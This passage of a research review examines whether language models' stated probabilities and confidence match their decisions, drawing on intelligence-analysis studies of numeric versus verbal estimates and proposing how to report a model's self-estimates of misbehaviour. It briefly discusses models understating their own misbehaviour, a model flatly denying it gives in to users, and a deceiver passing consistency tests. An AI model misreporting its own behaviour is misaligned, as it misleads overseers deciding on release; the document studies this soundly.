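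Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks. Two drew on real records of structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the diagnosis from the probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

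| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That description fits the averages and three of the four tasks, but not the heart disease task, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount.

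The second test went better. Nine of the 16 combinations passed the strict version, in which the sum has to rise whenever the choices change. Six were consistent only with a weaker version that lets the sum stay level, and one, Llama on the fever task, violated both.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If its underlying estimates range from 35% to 45% and it writes 40% for all of them, its decisions may still reflect the differences. Since models tend to state round numbers, some of these failures could come from stating probabilities too coarsely, which is the opposite of false precision. Random variation in the written number would have a similar effect. Recalibrating the probabilities did not fix the failures, which makes sense because recalibration can't restore distinctions the model never wrote down.

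If a model passes both tests, some roughly rational decision maker with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices. This does not prove that the model has those beliefs, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass both tests.

A model's stated probabilities could be perfectly coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and still have no connection with its decisions. Incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50% can be sold bets on both for a total of 1.10, though together the bets return at most 1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke the rules for updating probabilities on new evidence, but did much better when they could reason and run code. In the medical tasks, the models that did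 well on the decision tests did not necessarily have the most coherent probabilities.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated a written probability as one imperfect sign of an underlying belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a point on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, and 12 of these specified a threshold, how bad each kind of error was, or the terms of a bet. A threshold of one third, a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 should all lead to the same decision.

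There were 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and assumed that it affected every decision in a simple way:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

The values of α and β depend on the model and question. Together they set the threshold, the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and β also sets how sharply its behaviour changes there. If the threshold is one third and z is 60%, the model acts on 96% of runs when β = 3 but only 63% when β = 0.5. A single refusal after stating 60% is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, and researchers need to measure how often the model refuses.

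For the most capable models, a single underlying number, z, predicted the answers well. The researchers inferred z from the answers to the probability questions and used it to predict decisions. They also inferred it from decisions and used it to predict the answers to the probability questions. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two underlying numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the written probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power above chance that the researchers got from all the other answers together.

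A belief can predict decisions well even if the model doesn't apply the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision framed in terms of costs. Such a model might state 60% and turn down a bet that pays 2 to 1, yet accept the bet whenever it states 80%. Someone who had measured its threshold could still use its probabilities to predict which bets it was more likely to take. The strongest models came close to the thresholds in their instructions, whether the decision was framed as a bet or in terms of costs.

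This partly explains why Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion than Pal and colleagues, who checked whether models bet on the side their beliefs literally implied. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models and described the case in full in every prompt, while Pal and colleagues' questions about future events gave the models little information.

Beliefs can also change between conversations. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. If a model states a probability in one conversation and bets in another, the bet may therefore reflect different reasoning and a different belief.

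### Beliefs in strategic games

Games let researchers calculate the expected payoff of acting on a belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt listed the payoffs and the earlier moves. The researchers used a probe to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity, and separately asked the model to state them.

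The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones. Choosing the best action according to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny improvements, but the overall loss was large. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on its internal estimate would have closed almost all of the remaining gap. The models also missed much of the gain they could have made by acting on their stated beliefs.

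One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B, even if the internal estimate clearly favoured B. No belief about the opponent could justify this difference, so a forecast of the model's behaviour would need to account for the letter as well as the belief.

Newer models seem to have improved. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. This fits the trend in Smolin and Wilder's results and suggests that consistency can depend on how complicated the decision is.

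### Changing a model's confidence

A correlation between beliefs and decisions doesn't show that one affects the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect by changing a model's confidence directly and measuring how often it declined to answer.

Four models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on obscure facts and then saw them again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57%. Its confidence when it first answered, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did.

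To test causation, the researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly and subtracted its average internal activity in low-confidence cases from its average in high-confidence cases. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it read a new question made it act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it made the model act as if it were less confident. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and 7% with the strongest addition.

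This shows that the internal pattern affects abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the cases by subtracting the model's probability of abstaining from the probability of its best answer. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to pick the abstain option, and strengthening that tendency would unsurprisingly increase abstentions. Their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence has the same problem, because it counts a change in the probability of abstaining as a change in confidence.

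The researchers also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. They did abstain more as the threshold rose, unlike the models that faced rising penalties, perhaps because they no longer had to work out the threshold for themselves. But they didn't follow it exactly. The threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time was roughly

1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so the model was already abstaining on half of the questions that it should have answered without hesitation. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction. They tried 20 versions and used one that made it abstain every time when the threshold was 100%.

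Models also rated their confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers, but in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities.

### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may reflect something other than the chance of being right if it predicts abstention well but correctness poorly. Kumaran (2026) tested this with eight models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

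Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

On average, the model's confidence rating separated the answers it kept from those it withheld better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The average gap in AUROC was 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76 for the first and 0.60 for the second. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

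If a model's confidence predicts its decisions better than it predicts correctness, that gap alone doesn't show that the confidence reflects anything besides evidence about the answer. Suppose a model's confidence reflects only that evidence, and the model withholds every answer it rates below 50%. Its confidence will predict perfectly whether it gives an answer, but will predict correctness less well, because some confident answers are wrong.

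Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities explained. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later decision (typical AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence partly measures a readiness to stand by an answer. The case is weaker for models that reason first, because their final token probabilities capture less of the evidence.

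Gemma 4 31B's readiness to abstain was already present in its internal activity before the researchers mentioned abstaining. They could use the activity just after an answer to predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. They also isolated a pattern in the activity that was linked to stated confidence and unrelated to token probabilities. Shifting this pattern towards low confidence made Gemma withhold more answers.

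A model's stated confidence is therefore more like a forecast of its own behavior than it appears. But AUROC measures only how well the ratings rank answers, so a rating of 90% doesn't mean the model will keep 90% of such answers.

### Whether the written number causes the choice

A model's decision might match its stated probability for several reasons. Both might depend on the difficulty of the question and be predictable from it. Both might come from the same internal state, as Kumaran proposes for confidence and commitment. Or the model might base its decision on the number it has written.

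When a model states a probability in one conversation and makes the decision in another, it can't read the number and match its decision to it. Yamin and colleagues used this design, so any agreement they found between probabilities and diagnoses must have come from the case itself or from the way the model processed it. Researchers can then test whether a shared state is responsible by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the same change moves both the stated probability and the decision.

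Researchers can test whether a stated probability affects a model's actions by editing the number in the conversation and seeing whether the action rate changes. But an edited number may contradict the reasoning above it, and that contradiction might also affect what the model does. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing runs in which the model itself wrote different numbers, such as "70%" and "80%", after exactly the same text. The choice between those numbers was random, so any systematic difference in what the model does next must be an effect of what it wrote. This works only for numbers that the model would naturally write, so it can't test large changes.

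Sobotka and colleagues came closest to testing a written belief. When they pushed the model's internal estimate towards a different opponent, its play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of the repeated games, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they wrote the internal estimate into the prompt, the model's choices changed substantially, though it didn't reliably earn more points. This shows that a written belief can affect what a model does, but not that a model is guided by numbers it writes itself, because the researchers supplied the estimate and the model may have treated it as new information.

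A model's decisions may depend more on the reasoning it writes before a probability than on the probability itself. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning, a model's decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning. The reasoning was sampled at random, so its text must have caused the differences. A model that writes "60%" after an argument might make the same decision without writing the number.

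### From beliefs about the world to forecasts of conduct

A 60% risk of disease is a reason to order a test, but if a model puts its own chance of giving in to a user at 3.7%, that isn't a reason for it to give in or to hold firm. Spohn made the same point about the probabilities of acts in general. The threshold tests therefore don't apply to the act the model is forecasting.

Researchers could test whether a model's decisions follow the probabilities it states about its own actions. Suppose a model is about to negotiate for a company and can ask a person to supervise. If an unsupervised lie is 19 times as bad as unnecessary supervision, and supervision would prevent the lie, the threshold is 5%. The model should ask for supervision if it gives itself a 6% chance of lying, but not if it gives itself a 3.7% chance. Researchers could vary that ratio and see whether the model's requests changed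 at the right point.

Researchers could adapt the first test by Yamin and colleagues by letting the model negotiate alone whether or not it had asked for supervision. If, at the same stated probability, the model lied more often after asking for supervision than after declining it, its requests would contain information that the probability left out. The requests might then be a better warning of lying than the stated probability.

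A model's confidence in its answer may be the most useful number for predicting whether it will give in to pushback. Pal and colleagues found that models were somewhat more likely to give up answers they were less confident in, and Huang and Zhang found that models changed far more verdicts on questions where their first answers had been split. Asking about confidence also doesn't invite the flat denial that Llama-3.3-70B gave when asked how often it would give in. A developer could ask for a confidence rating on each answer, measure how often the model gives in at each level of confidence, and use those rates as the forecast.

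## How numeric estimates affect intelligence analysts and their readers

Developers often pass forecasts of a model's behaviour on to others, such as a manager who has to approve the model's release. If the forecast is 3.7%, the manager may assume that someone measured the rate carefully. Intelligence agencies have worried about this kind of misunderstanding since the 1950s, because their analysts give presidents and generals probabilities that rest largely on judgement.

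### From "serious possibility" to a seven-step scale

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

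Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, assigned numbers to words for probability. They began with eleven phrases, but dropped that version because its distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the evidence they usually had. Their second table had five steps, with approximate margins in percentage points: almost certain (93% ± 6), probable (75% ± 12), chances about even (50% ± 10), probably not (30% ± 10) and almost certainly not (7% ± 5). They reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. Some colleagues thought the table gave language a "bogus precision", and the CIA did not adopt it at the time.

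A vague phrase may have contributed to the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US military chiefs had told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount in the 2015 draft of their study of rounding that Kennedy took this as encouragement. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

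The National Intelligence University traces the present rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The current scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies.

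| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

This scale would work poorly for a model's estimates of how likely it is to misbehave, because it has one term for everything from 1% to 5% and none for 0.1% or 0.01%.

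The rules also forbid analysts to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Confidence describes the evidence behind an estimate of how likely an event is, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

### The charge that numbers create an illusion of rigour

Many intelligence professionals have objected to using percentages. Mark Lowenthal warns in his widely used textbook that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate stated that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that analysts in Canada gave similar reasons and also worried that managers could use numbers to score their performance.

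In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama wondered whether the numbers "disguised uncertainty", but they also showed that his advisers disagreed. The CIA had first told him that there was a "strong possibility". When he pressed the agency to be more explicit, its deputy director said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. Obama asked why they differed, and the deputy director explained that the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

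The charge of false precision combines the claim that estimates are more precise than is justified with the claim that their precision misleads readers. In the forecasting tournament, rounding skilled forecasters' estimates made them less accurate, which is evidence against the first claim, at least for whole percentages. The tournament has no bearing on the second, since readers could draw the wrong conclusions even from numbers whose precision is justified.

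### How readers responded to numbers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numeric estimates create an illusion of rigour for readers. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and people recruited online. The researchers reasoned that if numbers create this illusion, readers who see them should support risky actions more readily, react more strongly to good and bad news, or be less willing to wait for more information.

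In the main experiment, 208 officials and 1,458 online participants read three invented briefings, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some readers saw probabilities in words and others saw percentages. In the middle version of the hostage briefing, it was "likely" (or 65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" (or 80%) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Other versions were more optimistic or more pessimistic. Readers then rated their support for acting, and for waiting, from 1 to 7. The table shows how much support for acting changed when the briefing used percentages instead of words.

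| Briefing | Officials | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Aid to local forces | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All three | −0.10 | −0.45 |

Another 199 officials read only the middle version of the hostage briefing. Percentages lowered their average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Readers in the main experiment were also more willing to wait when they saw percentages. Percentages lowered online participants' support for the rescue by 0.16 points even in the optimistic versions, so they did not make good news more persuasive.

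These results contradict the charge, but they are weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in general. Across all three briefings, the drop of 0.10 among officials could easily be due to chance. The only clear drops in their support came from the middle version of the hostage briefing. Perhaps readers who saw 65% and 80% multiplied them and found that the rescue had only a 52% chance of success, while "likely" and "very likely" sounded better than that. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether readers weighed the risks more carefully or simply disliked basing decisions on numbers.

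The briefings also warned readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A bare percentage in a chatbot's reply has no such warning, so it could still mislead people in a way this experiment would not detect.

An earlier version of the study, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), also predicted that numbers would make readers more confident in their own decisions. Readers who saw percentages were slightly more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant.

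### How numbers affected the people who produced them

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 other online participants to estimate probabilities themselves. The 35 questions included whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether, within six months, Syria's president would be killed or no longer be living in the country. Some people answered with percentages and others chose from seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain".

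A percentage can be more extreme than any of the verbal terms, which would make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore replaced every answer, whether a term or a percentage, with the average percentage people had given within the same step of the scale. Percentages still had worse Brier scores than terms, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants.

Officials' estimates averaged 26 points from 50% when they used percentages and 19 points when they used words. Once the researchers accounted for how much extreme answers hurt accuracy in each format, the gap disappeared. They suggest that someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, while someone choosing from a list of terms can pick "very likely", which can mean as little as 80%.

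The size of the effect depends on what people mean by the words. If someone reserves "remote" for tiny risks, treating it as anything up to 14% misrepresents their answer. When the researchers instead used typical interpretations from older surveys, the gap shrank to 6% among officials and 4% among online participants, but it remained statistically significant.

Using percentages seemed to hurt weaker forecasters most. Without the quarter of people with the worst scores, the gap was 5% among officials and 3% online, and in the better half of each group there was no significant difference. This pattern is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it because the researchers sorted people by the same scores that the percentages may have worsened. If percentages turned some average forecasters into bad ones, leaving out the worst scorers would remove the people who had been affected.

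Friedman and colleagues still lean towards using numbers, because they expect training to correct the overconfidence.

### Two minutes of training

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

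A random subset of the officials first read a short text saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less extreme estimates. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the text (lower is better). This is a useful gain for an average of two minutes' reading, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250.

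Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The text therefore mainly corrected the level of officials' estimates and did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. A developer could warn a model that models tend to understate their own misbehaviour. By analogy, this might raise a prediction of 0% without making the model better at recognising the situations in which it is most likely to misbehave.

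Officials who answered in words were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman concludes that using words instead of numbers makes little difference to the bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% gap in the earlier experiment. Both formats can produce overconfidence even if one produces more of it, but the 2025 result is a reason not to expect much from switching to words.

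Friedman also found that the wording of a question can inflate an estimate. He asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. Researchers could check a model the same way by asking how likely it is to give in to a user and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to hold firm. If the answers don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong.

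### How differently people read the same word

People disagree widely about what most probability words mean. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement only on "probable" and some of its equivalents. Analysts also choose different words. Dhami describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts listed 170 different phrases they used for probabilities, although each analyst used only about eight.

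Publishing an official scale helps only if people look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors meant by words such as "unlikely". They compared each answer with the official range:

overlap = shared part of the two ranges / total span of the two ranges

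If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimate within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word with a range that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
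| The word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers with a link clicked it, and those who did used it for only about two of the eight sentences. The range in brackets worked much better because readers couldn't miss it, but the average overlap was still only about two thirds.

Readers also disagreed more about negative terms than positive ones. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This matters for reports of misbehaviour because a developer would mostly use negative terms in them.

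### Whether a decimal makes its source seem expert

The experiments on officials compared "likely" with 65%, and all their percentages were multiples of five. They therefore don't show whether adding a decimal, as in 65.3%, makes an estimate seem more trustworthy.

A decimal might make an estimate seem more precise than it is. It suggests a calculation, because people rarely produce decimals by guessing. Wintle and colleagues report that members of a Canadian intelligence unit resisted percentages for this reason, but were less opposed to scores out of ten, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts got used to these scores over eight years, and their manager found that the numbers drew more attention to the estimates. The analysts' resistance is evidence that they feared readers would misinterpret percentages, but it doesn't establish that readers did.

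An experiment could test whether decimals mislead readers by giving different readers the same report with an estimate of 4%, 3.7% or 3.72%. Readers would then say how they thought the author had arrived at the figure, how much they trusted it and whether they would pay for a further test. If the decimals led more readers to believe that someone had measured the rate, or made them less willing to pay for the test, the concern about false precision would be justified. The effect might also depend on the source, since some readers may expect a computer to produce decimals and attach no meaning to them.

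### Readers of model output

People already ask models for probabilities. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, for example, recommends that intelligence analysts ask a chatbot how likely an event is and compare its answer with their own. Research on how people respond to such answers has mostly covered confidence about facts, often expressed in words rather than numbers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

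Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though, because the researchers varied length themselves.

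Participants also saw explanations worded to express low, medium or high confidence, and they adjusted their estimates of the model's accuracy accordingly. When the wording matched the model's token probability for its answer, their estimates came closer to its actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Other studies also found that people respond to expressed confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question with the opening of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In all five languages tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on weak or moderate ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller effect on people's confidence in their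 own decisions. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when an AI adviser's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on advice. A manager might distrust a model's 3.7% estimate and still approve the release because no other figure is available.

Readers tend to follow the confidence a model expresses, which helps them only if that confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues could match the wording to a token probability that was a reasonable guide to whether the answer was right. Developers have no comparably good signal for most of a model's predictions about its own behaviour, which tend to be too favourable. If readers respond to "I would almost never do that" as they do to confident answers about geography, the statement will reassure them even when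 it is wrong.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

If a developer asks a model for a word instead of a number, the model and the reader may attach different probabilities to that word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Kent had reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate.

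Petridis and colleagues warn that a reader may underestimate the risk when a model calls something unlikely. When a model is predicting its own actions, this would add to the favourable bias. But the gap between models and people depends on which people the researchers use for comparison. Their human figures come from a review of 20 older studies, in which the averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to only 85%, compared with about 96% for the models. Wintle's participants gave averages of 22% and 75% when they saw the words without any context, which add up to 97%. The models may therefore be closer to present-day readers than the older studies suggest.

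A further test measured how much a model loses by translating a number into a word:

1. The researchers gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability.
2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number.
3. They calculated the difference between the two numbers and averaged it over 150 trials.

| Model | Average difference, in points |
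|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

A model that answered 50 every time in the second step would have an average difference of about 25, so the last two did worse. Some loss is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. If it converts those phrases back to k different numbers, the average difference can't be lower than about 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, which gives a minimum of about 1.7 points, so most of its error came from inconsistency.

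These averages cover the whole scale, and the error could be smaller near zero. But even a 4-point error would be larger than the entire 3.7%. A developer who wants to compare small risks shouldn't ask a model to express them in words.

### What may not carry over from analysts to models

Obama could ask the CIA's deputy director why he had said 60%, and the answer gave him a reason to discount the higher estimate. A manager can also ask a model to explain its 3.7%, but the model writes the explanation afterward and may not use whatever led to the number. The explanation can still help if it shows that the model was describing a policy instead of estimating a frequency.

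Analysts can also build up a track record. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. The forecasts were underconfident, unlike the intuitive guesses of the officials in his surveys. Someone who knew this record could correct the unit's later forecasts. A model's record may become useless when its developer updates the model, but developers can build a new record much faster than an intelligence agency can, because they can run the same situation a thousand times.

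Producing numbers might not affect models the way it affects people, either. Some of the officials' overconfidence with percentages may have come from how people adjust downwards from certainty, and a model needn't work the same way. In the translation study, models were better calibrated with verbal labels than with numbers, but they were judging the correctness of words they had already written. Researchers could test self-predictions directly by asking models for percentages in one group of conversations and for terms with defined ranges in another, then comparing both with measured behaviour.

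Readers' responses are more likely to carry over to language models, because the readers are people in both cases. The main uncertainty is whether they treat a model's estimates as they would an analyst's. The officials knew that the estimates came from human experts who admitted that their evidence was incomplete. Someone who believes that a model can inspect its own workings might treat its estimate of its own behaviour as a measurement.

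### Ways of reporting a self-estimate

Suppose a model states a 3.7% chance of giving in to a particular objection, then gives in on 120 of 1,000 test runs. A developer could report this in several ways.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Word | "There is almost no chance that the model will give in." |
| Word with a range | "There is almost no chance (1–5%) that the model will give in." |
| Rounded number | "The model estimates its chance of giving in at about 4%." |
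| Range from the model | "The model estimates its chance of giving in at 2% to 6%." |
| Measured rate | "The model gave in on 120 of 1,000 runs, or 12% (95% confidence interval: 10% to 14%)." |

A word alone is the worst choice, since readers will interpret it differently and can't check it. Adding the range in brackets largely solves the problem of differing interpretations. But both versions in the table leave out where the estimate came from, so a reader might think the developer had tested the model.

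The rounded number is clearer, and rounding loses little accuracy when the model's estimates are as inaccurate as they usually are. In this example, though, "about 4%" is as wrong as 3.7%. For very rare acts, the developer should round to a power of ten instead.

A model can write "2% to 6%" as easily as "3.7%", even though the range looks more modest. Researchers can check such ranges by asking a model for many that it says have a 90% chance of containing the measured rate. About 90% of them should contain it, apart from sampling error. Until someone has done this, the width of the range is no better supported than the decimal. Asking the same question 20 times and reporting the spread of the answers would show how stable the estimate is, but not whether it is accurate, because a model that writes 0% every time would show no spread even if it were wrong.

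The confidence interval around a measured rate has a firmer basis because it follows from the number of runs. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. But the interval covers only chance variation under the tested conditions, so the report should specify the wording of the objection, the temperature and the model version.

The most informative report would give the measured rate first and the model's own estimate next to it, as in "gave in on 120 of 1,000 runs (12%); the model had predicted about 4%". Giving both also starts a track record for the model's predictions. If nobody has measured the behaviour, the report should include that fact beside the number, as in "about 4% by the model's own estimate, untested". A footnote or a link would probably not be enough, because few of Wintle's readers opened the scale.
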